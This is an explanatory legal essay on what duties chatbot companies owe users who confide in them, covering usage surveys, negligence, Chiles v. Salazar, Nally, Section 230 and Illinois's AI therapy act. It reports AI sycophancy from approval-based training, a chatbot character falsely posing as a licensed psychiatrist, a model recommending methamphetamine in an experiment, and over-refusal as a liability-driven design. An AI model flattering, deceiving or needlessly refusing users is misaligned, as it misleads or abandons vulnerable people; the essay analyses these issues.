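# Legal duties for AI systems that people use as counselors

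## Chatbots as counselors and the legal ideas the question needs

A de facto counselor is a system that people use for emotional or psychological help, whatever its maker says it is for. Most are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which companies do not market as therapy. Others are companion chatbots, which companies build to keep up a personal relationship with the user. A software company has no therapist's license and does not automatically take on the known set of legal duties that comes with one, so courts and legislatures have to work out what it owes to the people who confide in its product and to anyone those people might hurt.

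### How many people confide in chatbots

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab published an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The advice figure probably includes many requests that therapists would not consider part of their work, and the companion figure is closer to a measure of counseling use. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to it.

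Figures for adults are mostly lower and vary with the wording of the question. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, and one in ten said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half of the adults don't use chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of those who do. Only 4% said they use chatbots for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

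KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults at almost the same time and found that 16% had used AI for information or advice on mental health or emotional wellbeing in the past year. That figure includes people who only looked up symptoms. When KFF asked who had talked through personal concerns with AI as if with a companion, 9% of adults said they had, which is close to Pew's figure. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users", but its looser definition could include people who use a chatbot for amusement. Half of that group, or about 13% of adults online, said they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. Together, these surveys suggest that roughly one American adult in ten uses a chatbot as a counselor in the ordinary sense of the word.

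In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, including support, companionship and social interaction. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts weekly use at 8% and daily use at 4%. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) notes that few population-level estimates of this kind exist. None of these surveys checked people's answers against what they had typed.

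About as many young Americans have turned to a chatbot for emotional help as have received counseling from a professional. In November 2025 the research organization RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had gone to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that 19.8% had received counseling from a mental health professional. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody about it. Most American teens and tweens say they use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half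 of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures this use from conversation logs. The AI company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 unique users, and used software to find those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. Roughly 6% of the conversations qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers and 12% about relationships, so much of this guidance is unlike therapy. Anthropic writes that Claude is not designed for medical guidance or professional care, but it also found people telling Claude they were using it because they could not get or afford a professional.

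That last finding matters for any legal rule because it bears on what users would do without the chatbot. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, and only 42% of all adults who had used it this way followed up with a mental health professional. Secrecy matters too, since 39% of companion users in Elon University's survey had told AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent described it as a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action." A rule requiring companies to act on such messages would take away part of what that person values.

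### A running example

A fictional case helps to distinguish the legal views. Mara, an adult, confides in a general-purpose chatbot every night for two months. The company that trained the model also runs the product, and it says in its terms of use that the chatbot does not provide medical or psychological care. In the third week, Mara asks whether she should stop taking her antidepressant. In the sixth week, she writes that she has thought about suicide. At the end of the second month, she writes that she wants to hurt her former partner, Daniel, and gives his full name. The company's software flags the messages about suicide and Daniel, but not the question about medication. No employee has yet read any of the conversation. The example does not specify how the chatbot replies or what the company does after each flag, because those points are in dispute.

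### What negligence requires

Negligence is the part of the law that deals with careless harm. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind for which courts award money.

A judge normally decides whether a duty exists. If the judge finds none, the case ends before a jury can hear how the company designed or monitored its product, so defendants have good reason to fight hardest at this stage.

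Breach means falling short of the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the precaution is to have staff read every flagged message. B then includes their pay, and arguably also the cost to users whom a false alarm exposes to their families or the police. Courts seldom do the arithmetic. The accuracy of the flags still matters a great deal to it, since bad flags raise the burden and prevent less harm.

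To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it is the sort of harm that made the conduct careless. If Mara stops her antidepressant and relapses, her lawyer has to show that a different answer would have kept her on it. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases because courts traditionally regarded suicide as a person's own independent act, which cut off the liability of anyone who had contributed earlier. There were exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jails that had the person in their care.

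Bodily injury and death count as damage in a negligence claim. Distress alone counts only in limited circumstances, so a user who spent months talking to a flattering chatbot and ended up lonelier may have no claim.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger. In most American states, someone who sees a stranger drowning in a pond and walks on is not liable, however easy the rescue would have been, although someone who pushed the stranger in would be liable for what follows. But Vermont and Minnesota fine people who fail to give reasonable help in an emergency, and France and Germany make it a crime.

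Judges and scholars have defended this starting point by arguing that a duty not to injure others leaves people free to do anything else, while a duty to rescue makes them set aside their own affairs for someone else's benefit. There may also be a hundred bystanders and no principled way to choose which one to hold liable. A bystander who does nothing leaves the victim no worse off than if the bystander had never been there. Critics reply that these arguments are weak when the rescue is almost no burden and only one person can carry it out. A company whose software has just flagged a threat is close to that position.

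Mara's conversations could involve both acts and omissions by the company. If the chatbot tells her to stop her antidepressant, the company's product has arguably created a risk, and a court can apply the ordinary duty of care if it accepts that a chatbot's words are the company's conduct. If the company does nothing about her threat, it has failed to prevent harm that Mara herself would cause. But if the chatbot has spent the evening agreeing that Daniel deserves whatever he gets, the complaint is again about something the product did. Much of the litigation strategy in this field consists of describing the same transcript as an act or as an omission.

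A special relationship, the main exception to the no-rescue rule, is a tie that makes a person legally responsible for failing to prevent harm. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a digest of the common law that many American courts follow, lists the accepted relationships. Some require one party to protect the other. A railway owes reasonable protection to its passengers, an innkeeper to guests, a school to its students, and a jail to its prisoners. Others involve a person who may endanger third parties, such as parents with their young children, custodians with the people they hold, and mental health professionals with their patients. In these relationships, one side tends to depend on the other or to have knowledge or control that outsiders lack.

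The relationship between a chatbot company and its user is not on the list. Courts can add to the list, and the argument for adding this relationship is that Mara depends on the product and only the company knows what she wrote. The argument against is that the company has never examined her, can control her only by closing her account, and deals with millions of people at once. A duty could also arise without such a relationship, because a person who voluntarily begins to help someone must do so with reasonable care, at least where carelessness would increase the danger or the other person relies on the help. Whether running software that flags suicidal messages counts as beginning to help is an open question. If it does, the awkward result is that a company could avoid this duty by not looking for such messages.

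### What a license does

A professional license is permission from the state to do work that the law closes to everyone else. To become a therapist, a person has to complete a degree, practice under supervision and pass an examination. The licensing statute defines a scope of practice, which is the set of activities reserved for license holders. It usually protects the title too, making it an offense for unlicensed people to present themselves as licensed psychologists. A state board can discipline license holders or revoke their licenses.

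Courts also measure a therapist against what competent members of the profession would do, which usually requires expert testimony. Therapists must keep confidences, with exceptions for danger and child abuse. An unlicensed adviser who carelessly injures someone can still face an ordinary negligence claim, and may also face a charge of unlicensed practice. The lack of a license in Mara's case therefore leaves open what the company owes her, but it removes the ready-made professional standard that a court would otherwise use to judge the answer.

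### Developer and deployer

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a small firm can rent a model from a large one, give it a name and a personality, and sell it as a companion. The developer then controls how the model tends to answer, while the deployer controls the standing instructions, age checks, monitoring and marketing.

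The split matters for memory. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. It seems to remember because the surrounding product stores earlier conversations or a profile and feeds them back in. Without that layer, the model would receive the message about Daniel but nothing from the previous two months. A court asking who could have noticed the pattern would look first at whoever built the memory feature.

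Bertina and Shakeri conclude more broadly that people experience a counselor who understands them while no one is straightforwardly responsible, because responsibility has spread across model designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves. This is a persuasive description of how these conversations feel, but it goes too far as a legal claim. A company is a legal person, and a plaintiff can sue it without showing that a mind produced the answer. Courts also have long experience dividing a loss among several defendants. The unsettled question is which company owed which duty.

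### Two meanings of "warn"

Lawyers use "warn" for two quite different duties. Under the first, a therapist in many American states must protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, and warning that person is one way to do so. The warning goes to someone outside the therapy, concerns one patient on one occasion, and discloses something said in confidence.

Failure to warn, by contrast, is a product liability claim that a maker knew or should have known about a danger in its product and did not tell users. Such a warning goes to every user, ideally before any harm occurs, and does not disclose anyone's confidential information.

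In the example, telling Daniel or the police about Mara's message would be the kind of warning a therapist gives. Telling Mara on her first evening that the chatbot tends to agree with its users, and that she should take questions about medication to her doctor, would be a product warning. A company could give an excellent product warning and still leave Daniel in danger, or call the police and still be liable to Mara for never telling her about the product's risks. A headline about an AI company's "duty to warn" can refer to either kind of warning.

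### Training on approval

Companies shape a chatbot's manner partly through approval-based training. After a model has learned to predict text, people or other models compare its answers and pick the better ones, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Some developers also use ratings from users. People often like being told they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

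How much people like an answer is a poor guide to whether it helps them. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions that members of the public had put to therapists online and compared the therapists' replies with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The 150 users and 23 licensed therapists who rated them were not told that any came from a machine, and they found the chatbots' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Yet 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist if they needed support. The models date from 2024 and newer ones write better, but the study measured how the answers read and did not test whether they helped anyone get well. In a RAND survey, 92% of young users called chatbots' advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's researchers say this figure may reflect the chatbots' flattery more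 than the quality of their advice.

In Anthropic's study of Claude, an automatic grader, itself a version of Claude, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude's first answer and 9% when the user did not. Anthropic reports that the rate in relationship conversations was about half as high in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. A person in Mara's position, who has a grievance against a former partner and is talking to Claude with no one else there to give the other side, is having the kind of conversation in which the study found more sycophancy.

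## The view that conversation is speech and carries no counselor's duties

The view most favorable to the companies is that Mara has spent two months in conversation, and that talking with a willing adult is not professional practice. People have long taken their troubles to friends, bartenders, clergy and advice columnists, who need no license and aren't held to a therapist's standard of care. No clear line separates therapy from an ordinary talk about a breakup, and a state that draws one lets its officials influence what people may tell each other about grief or marriage. The terms of use state that the product does not provide care, and Mara can stop reading whenever she likes.

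Defenders of this view accept that companies, like everyone else, must obey the laws against fraud, defamation, negligence and deceptive business practices. States have also begun to apply other existing laws to chatbots. Pennsylvania relied on medical licensing law when it sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. The state alleges that a character called Emilie posed as a psychiatrist and made up a state medical license number. Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* describes the suit as part of a growing effort by states to apply old statutes to AI companies. Kentucky had already sued the same company, in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot. But a rule against posing as a psychiatrist would do little to help Mara if her chatbot never claimed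 to be one.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chiles*

The constitutional part of the argument now rests largely on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors. The statute defined conversion therapy as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It allowed counselors to support clients who were exploring their identity or going through a gender transition. Violators risked a fine, probation or the loss of their license.

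Chiles said some of her young clients wanted to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at home in their bodies. She asked a federal court to stop Colorado from applying the law to what she said to them, but did not contest the ban on physical treatments. Two lower courts refused, reasoning that Colorado was regulating professional conduct and restricted speech only incidentally, so the state had to show only that its law was rationally related to a legitimate aim.

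On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by 8 votes to 1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality". He relied on two earlier cases in which governments had tried to treat speech as conduct. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state had prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace merely because he wore a jacket with a crude anti-draft slogan. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the federal government had threatened to prosecute lawyers, doctors and others for advising foreign groups it classed as terrorist.

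The majority accepted that some laws can restrict speech even though their purpose is something else. A state may punish an offer to sell contraband because the words are part of a crime, and it may enforce a ban on outdoor fires against a protester who burns a flag because the ban applies regardless of the fire's message. Colorado's law fit neither example, since Chiles wanted to discuss changes that her clients could lawfully try to make, and the state objected to the content of her speech.

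Gorsuch also drew on *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy clinics, which generally oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state paid for abortions for some low-income patients. The state defended the rule as a regulation of "professional speech". The Court refused to recognize professional speech as a category with weaker protection, but it allowed two exceptions: rules that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information, and rules about professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally. It also ruled against requiring unlicensed clinics to give notice that they were unlicensed, because California had not shown a real harm that justified the burden. A state that wants chatbots to carry notices will have to address that part of *NIFLA* too.

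Because Colorado's law restricted speech by its content, and even by the opinion expressed, the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny. Under this test, the government must prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing suicide would almost certainly count as compelling. A state regulating chatbots would have more trouble showing that no rule restricting less speech would work about as well. Few laws pass the test, though the one in *Holder* did. The justices sent Chiles's case back for the lower courts to apply it but, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

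A concession made at oral argument may be the most useful part of the case for chatbot companies. Colorado's side agreed that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice that Chiles wanted to give. A company can argue that its product may therefore give the same advice. But the state was describing how far its own statute went, and the Court did not hold that a state could never regulate coaches.

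### How far the ruling reaches

Colorado had allowed counselors to argue one side of a public controversy and forbidden them to argue the other. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority for that reason and wrote separately about laws that restrict a subject without taking a side. Such a law, she wrote, "would raise a different and more difficult question". Courts have often relaxed the test where they see no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas they dislike, and Kagan thought that rules for doctors' and counselors' offices might qualify. Most proposed duties for chatbots look more like the laws she described than like Colorado's ban. Illinois's law reserving therapy for licensed professionals, for instance, applies regardless of the opinions a chatbot expresses.

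Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, doubted that health regulation could be neutral in this way, because a standard of care exists to favor some advice over other advice. A state may forbid a doctor to encourage a patient's suicide or a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, and each rule prohibits one message while permitting its opposite. Jackson would have asked whether the state was regulating treatment and restricting speech only incidentally, or was trying to suppress an idea. On her reading of *NIFLA*, Colorado was regulating treatment, even though Chiles's treatment consisted of words. She cited medical licensing dating to 1639 and malpractice suits as old as the country, and warned that therapy by speech might now be impossible to regulate.

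Kagan replied that Jackson had collapsed a settled distinction between restricting a topic and restricting a viewpoint. The disagreement has practical consequences for chatbots. A rule that a chatbot must refer suicidal users to a crisis line is fairly easy to defend as neutral. A rule that it must never validate a wish to die addresses the more dangerous behavior but is harder to defend as neutral, because it allows the chatbot to argue only against suicide. Kagan and Sotomayor left the question open, and Jackson would probably uphold both rules. The other six justices have not said how they would rule on either.

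Jackson's own exception would not clearly cover Mara's conversations. She confined it to health professionals who speak to a patient within a professional relationship, on matters within their expertise and in order to provide care, and a general-purpose chatbot has neither a patient nor a profession. Her reason for the exception, that patients cannot sort through competing medical opinions for themselves, fits Mara's conversations better, because someone asking a chatbot whether to stop an antidepressant has the same difficulty.

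Two parts of the majority opinion also limit how much it helps companies. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, which is different from dictating its members' views. A state that bars unlicensed providers from therapy can claim to follow that tradition, although Gorsuch also noted that the first state bill to license counselors dates only from 1976. He also distinguished malpractice suits, which leave room for protected speech because they require breach, causation and injury, whereas Colorado threatened counselors with punishment whether or not anyone had been hurt. A negligence suit by Mara would have to meet similar requirements. The opinion therefore gives companies a much stronger argument against rules about what a chatbot may say than against liability for injuries the chatbot has caused.

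Commentators who disagree about whether *Chiles* was right tend to agree that it will affect more than counseling. In *SCOTUS to Colorado*, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, welcomes the decision as a clarification of existing doctrine with effects far beyond counseling. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, which opposes the ruling, argues that it sharply reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say.

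Litigants have acted on that expectation. In July 2026, *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, by the lawyers Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), described a first group of cases, none of which concerned a law on AI therapy. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, cited *Chiles* in its challenge to a New York law on pricing algorithms. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April over a statute on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that it would force xAI's staff to change editorial decisions made in building the model. Another developer could raise the same argument against a law prescribing how it trains a chatbot. No court has tested the argument in xAI's case, because Colorado repealed the relevant provisions in May. Graves and colleagues think courts may yet confine *Chiles* to its facts.

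xAI later sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused in September to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The closest cases to chatbot regulation may be those about warning labels. NetChoice (2026) quoted *Chiles* in a complaint against a Minnesota law that makes social media companies display mental health warnings, and a federal judge had already blocked a similar Colorado law in 2025. If the companies win these cases, states will find it harder to require warnings on chatbots.

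### Whether a model's output is anyone's speech

Chiles was a person with her own views, and the majority wrote about every individual's right to decide how to speak. But no one at the company that runs Mara's chatbot chose or knew of the sentences she read. The federal court in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI declined to decide whether such output is speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes Matthew Bergman, whose law center represents plaintiffs, as saying that chatbot output does not communicate a person's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology responds that leaving the output unprotected would let governments control, based on viewpoint, what people can learn from chatbots.

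Branum's worry is serious even if the model is not a speaker. The First Amendment also protects an interest in receiving information, so a law forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion or a political party would still affect users. The company also makes choices, in training and in its standing instructions, that resemble editorial policy, but they are a weaker basis for protecting a reply that the developer did not intend and would have prevented if it could. A court could sensibly protect chatbots against censorship of ideas and still let Mara sue over dangerous advice about her medication.

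### The pastors in *Nally*

The leading case for the claim that an unlicensed listener owes no counselor's duties is the Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who died by suicide in 1979 at age 24, had talked about his depression with several pastors at his church. While in the hospital after an earlier attempt, he told two of them that he was sorry to have survived, and they did not tell the staff. His parents sued the church and four pastors. An appeals court held that nontherapist counselors, religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to professionals who can help. The state's highest court reversed. All seven justices agreed to end the case, but the Los Angeles Times article *Justices Reject ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Claim in Suicide* reported that they split 5 to 2 on whether the pastors had owed a duty.

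The majority found no special relationship between Nally and the pastors. California courts had found such a relationship in suicide cases where a hospital had the patient in its care and knew of the danger. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. They knew he might be suicidal, but the court held that knowing of a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. It also thought the link between the pastors' conduct and his death was tenuous, because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks and his family had rejected advice to hospitalize him.

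The court also reasoned on policy grounds that a duty to refer might stifle free and religious counseling and deter people from seeking help for fear that what they said would lead to involuntary commitment. California's legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counselors and protected volunteers who give emergency aid. The court held that extending liability to "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships" would conflict with that policy. It also doubted that judges could set one standard for pastors of many faiths. In a footnote, it left open whether unlicensed counselors who hold themselves out as professionals could be liable.

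Justice Marcus Kaufman, joined by Justice Allen Broussard, would have recognized a small duty. The church had about 50 counselors and scheduled sessions, and its training guide listed deep depression and schizophrenia among the problems its counselors could handle. Kaufman reasoned that because the pastors had invited Nally's trust, they had to recognize the limits of their competence and advise him to see a professional. They had met this duty by doing so several times.

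### *Nally* applied to a company

Some of this reasoning applies to Mara's chatbot. The company has no more control over her home than the pastors had over Nally's. Its software has flagged her messages about suicide, but the flags would show only that the company knew of the danger, and under *Nally* knowledge alone did not create a duty. The concern that a duty would drive people away is at least as strong here, since many users choose a chatbot because it will not report them. A California judge who followed *Nally* closely could dismiss a claim based only on the company's failure to refer her.

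The policy about volunteers does not carry over to a company that charges for its product, or offers a free version to win customers, because the company is in business and can price and insure its liability. The problem of many faiths also disappears. A duty to refer would not be hard to carry out either, because a program that can detect a message about suicide can also display a referral at once.

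The stored record also changes what a plaintiff can prove. Nally's parents had no transcript of his counseling. They offered a tape of a class that one pastor taught well over a year after the death, but the trial judge excluded it as a poor guide to what the pastor had told Nally. Mara's lawyer could obtain the full text of her conversations with the chatbot. That record might also help the company by showing that the chatbot urged her to see a doctor, as the pastors had urged Nally. But the court doubted causation in Nally's case because many professionals had seen him. If someone has told only a chatbot, as most of the young chatbot users in RAND's survey had, the chatbot's failure to refer them to a professional could matter more.

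*Nally* also dealt with a failure to act, so the company cannot rely on it if Mara's chatbot encourages her to stop her medication or agrees that she would be better off dead. The footnote about holding out creates a further risk for a company whose product calls itself a therapist. *Nally* offers reasonable protection against a general duty to prevent suicide, but much less against liability for what a chatbot says.

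### The argument from access

This view also rests on a practical claim that many users, especially those without insurance, have no therapist to go to. If a company faces a lawsuit whenever a conversation about grief ends badly, its cheapest precaution is to make the chatbot refuse such conversations. Many users who can't afford a therapist would then have nobody to talk to. In Learned Hand's inequality, the burden of a precaution includes the help that people lose because of it.

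This is a good argument against duties that would make chatbots refuse or report too readily. It has less force against Kaufman's duty, since advising someone to see a professional takes nothing away from a person who can't find one. The argument also assumes that talking to a chatbot is better than talking to no one, which is an empirical question. And the lack of alternatives partly supports the case for a duty, because dependence counts in favor of a special relationship, and a person with no one else to ask depends more on the answer.

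### Section 230

Companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The word "another" makes this defense difficult for a chatbot company, because Mara wrote the questions but the company's own model produced the answers. Even Reason, a libertarian magazine that values the law highly, treats the chatbot as the speaker.

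The companies' best reply is that a model only recombines what other people wrote. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, published the objection that human speech also rearranges words the speaker has heard or read before. A false statement that appeared nowhere until the chatbot produced it is hard to attribute to anyone else. The two legislators who drafted Section 230 have said they oppose extending it to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review. GZERO Media reports that Gorsuch, at an oral argument before he wrote *Chiles*, suggested that Section 230 would not protect chatbots.

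Courts have not settled how Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, applies to generative AI. Crowell & Moring's survey of the cases, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), calls this an issue of first impression, meaning that no precedent governs it. A federal court in California has held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. In two cases about Meta's AI advertising tools, the same court treated Meta's contribution to the content as a question of fact. Appeals courts disagree even about older software. One protected Facebook's algorithm for suggesting content, while another let a suit proceed over a dangerous video that TikTok had recommended to a child. A chatbot that writes its own replies is further from the law's original purpose than any of these. Fortune (2025) reported that, as of October 2025,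 Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in its defense.

A company that relies on both Section 230 and the First Amendment also has to reconcile the two defenses. To invoke *Chiles*, it would describe the chatbot's answers as its own expression, but to invoke Section 230, it would have to attribute them to someone else. If the Section 230 defense succeeded, it would also undercut the claim that general law is enough, because the statute would then block many of the ordinary lawsuits that claim depends on.

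## The view that only licensed professionals should provide therapy

Most psychotherapy, like AI counseling, consists of talk, yet every American state licenses people who do it for a living. Supporters of this view want a similar rule for software, under which a licensed person would have to be in charge of any product that does a therapist's work. A company that couldn't arrange this would not be allowed to offer the product.

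Supporters of this view base their argument partly on training. A student therapist spends years learning to ask questions before giving advice, to notice what a client avoids, and to recognize when a problem calls for a doctor. An opinion piece in Maine's Sun Journal supporting a 2026 state bill argued that licensing exists to keep untrained people out of such work and that chatbots lack the nuance a person brings to it.

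The stronger part of the argument concerns accountability for mistakes, since people who take advice from someone without a license have no board to complain to and no settled standard of care to rely on in court. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in legal practice, where the client of an unlicensed adviser has no attorney-client privilege and generally no malpractice claim.

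Their study also measured how much licensed work chatbots do. They collected 65 court decisions about people who had practiced law without a license, turned the facts into requests for help, and sent these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Software classified 58.4% of the responses as work that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models did more of this work and referred people to lawyers less often. Four lawyers read ten transcripts each and found that the chatbots often gave advice without first asking for essential facts. A chatbot that told Mara how to stop her antidepressant without asking about her dose or her history would make the same mistake. However, the lawyers read only 40 transcripts, and the study did not compare the advice with having no help at all.

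Licensing also protects the people who hold licenses. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers file more of the complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. It is also unclear whether professional training produces better therapy. The psychologists Jeffrey Berman and Nicholas Norton analyzed 32 studies in 1985 and found that professionals and helpers with much less training got about equally good results. The less-trained helpers often worked under supervision, however, and the finding has no bearing on discipline or liability.

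### Illinois's act, clause by clause

Both chambers of the Illinois General Assembly unanimously passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) helped develop it with the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. The department announced that the act would protect patients and the jobs of behavioral health providers (IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025)). It also mentioned a chatbot that had recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. That example came from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to win the approval of simulated users, so it is better evidence about approval-based training than about products on sale.

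The central clause forbids any individual, corporation or entity to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes this definition very broad, since a choir or a walking group may improve someone's mental health.

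The act lists the license holders who may conduct therapy, including psychologists, social workers, counselors and even music therapists, but it excludes physicians. Read literally, the act would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy. A court would surely avoid that result, but the slip suggests that judges will sometimes have to follow the act's purpose rather than its exact words.

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and general messages about appointments. They may also use it for what the act calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data and finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for whatever the system produces. If software records or transcribes a session for such support, the client must first be told in writing what the software is for and must consent to it. Accepting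 general terms of use does not count as consent.

A professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. A therapist who runs session transcripts through a program that looks for signs of suicidal thinking might break the rule on detecting mental states. *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a close reading by levon003, a blogger who is not a lawyer, adds that the rule might also cover ordinary moderation filters in online communities run by mental health professionals. Mara's chatbot has no licensed professional behind it, so none of these limits applies to it. Neither does the act's confidentiality clause, which covers only communications with licensed professionals.

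IDFPR can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If every conversation counts, the total would be ruinous for a company with many users in Illinois, but if offering the product counts only once, the penalty would be trivial for a large company. The money goes to the department, and the act does not give injured users a right to sue.

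The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". Religious counseling must come from clergy or other religious leaders acting within their religious duties, and peer support from individuals with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. levon003 concludes that spiritual chatbots and machine-written advice in online health communities stay legal, but this is doubtful because a language model fits neither definition. The self-help exception is the only one a chatbot company could use with much confidence.

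### Whether the Illinois act covers a general-purpose chatbot

One argument for covering Mara's chatbot is that the act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company can break the act without ever using the word "therapy". The act's stated purpose also includes protecting consumers from "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The drafters exempted self-help materials, which suggests that they expected their definition to cover many things that nobody sells as therapy. If the chatbot has spent several weeks taking Mara through exercises for her depression, the company has arguably provided a service that treats her mental health, whatever its terms of use say.

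The case against applying the ban here starts with the phrase "services provided to", which suggests that the provider's intent matters. The company provides a tool for writing, coding and answering questions, and Mara chose to use it as a counselor. The act also defines therapeutic communication as taking place in "a clinical or professional setting", which excludes her bedroom. That definition governs what licensed professionals may let AI do, not the general ban, but it gives some idea of what the legislators intended. Representative Bob Morgan, a sponsor, said in IDFPR's announcement that relaxation and calming apps would stay available. A judge who worried about *Chiles* would also have a reason to choose the narrower reading, because courts try to interpret statutes in ways that avoid constitutional problems.

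The narrow reading is more likely to prevail for a general-purpose chatbot that has not been adapted for therapy, but it weakens as the product moves closer to treatment. A deployer that pays for access to a model, instructs it to deliver a course of cognitive behavioral therapy, and sells it as a "wellness companion" has shown that the service is meant to provide treatment, and a disclaimer would not help much.

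The self-help exception also raises a difficulty because it was plainly written for books and worksheets. In cases about unlicensed legal practice, courts usually separate general information, which anyone may give, from advice applied to one person's situation. Under that test, an explanation of how grief affects sleep is self-help material, but a plan based on Mara's account of her breakup is not. Illinois did not write the test into its act, but a court might borrow it.

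The act may not cover her question about the antidepressant. Most of the professionals on Illinois's list cannot prescribe or stop medication, so answering that question looks more like practicing medicine, which an older statute governs.

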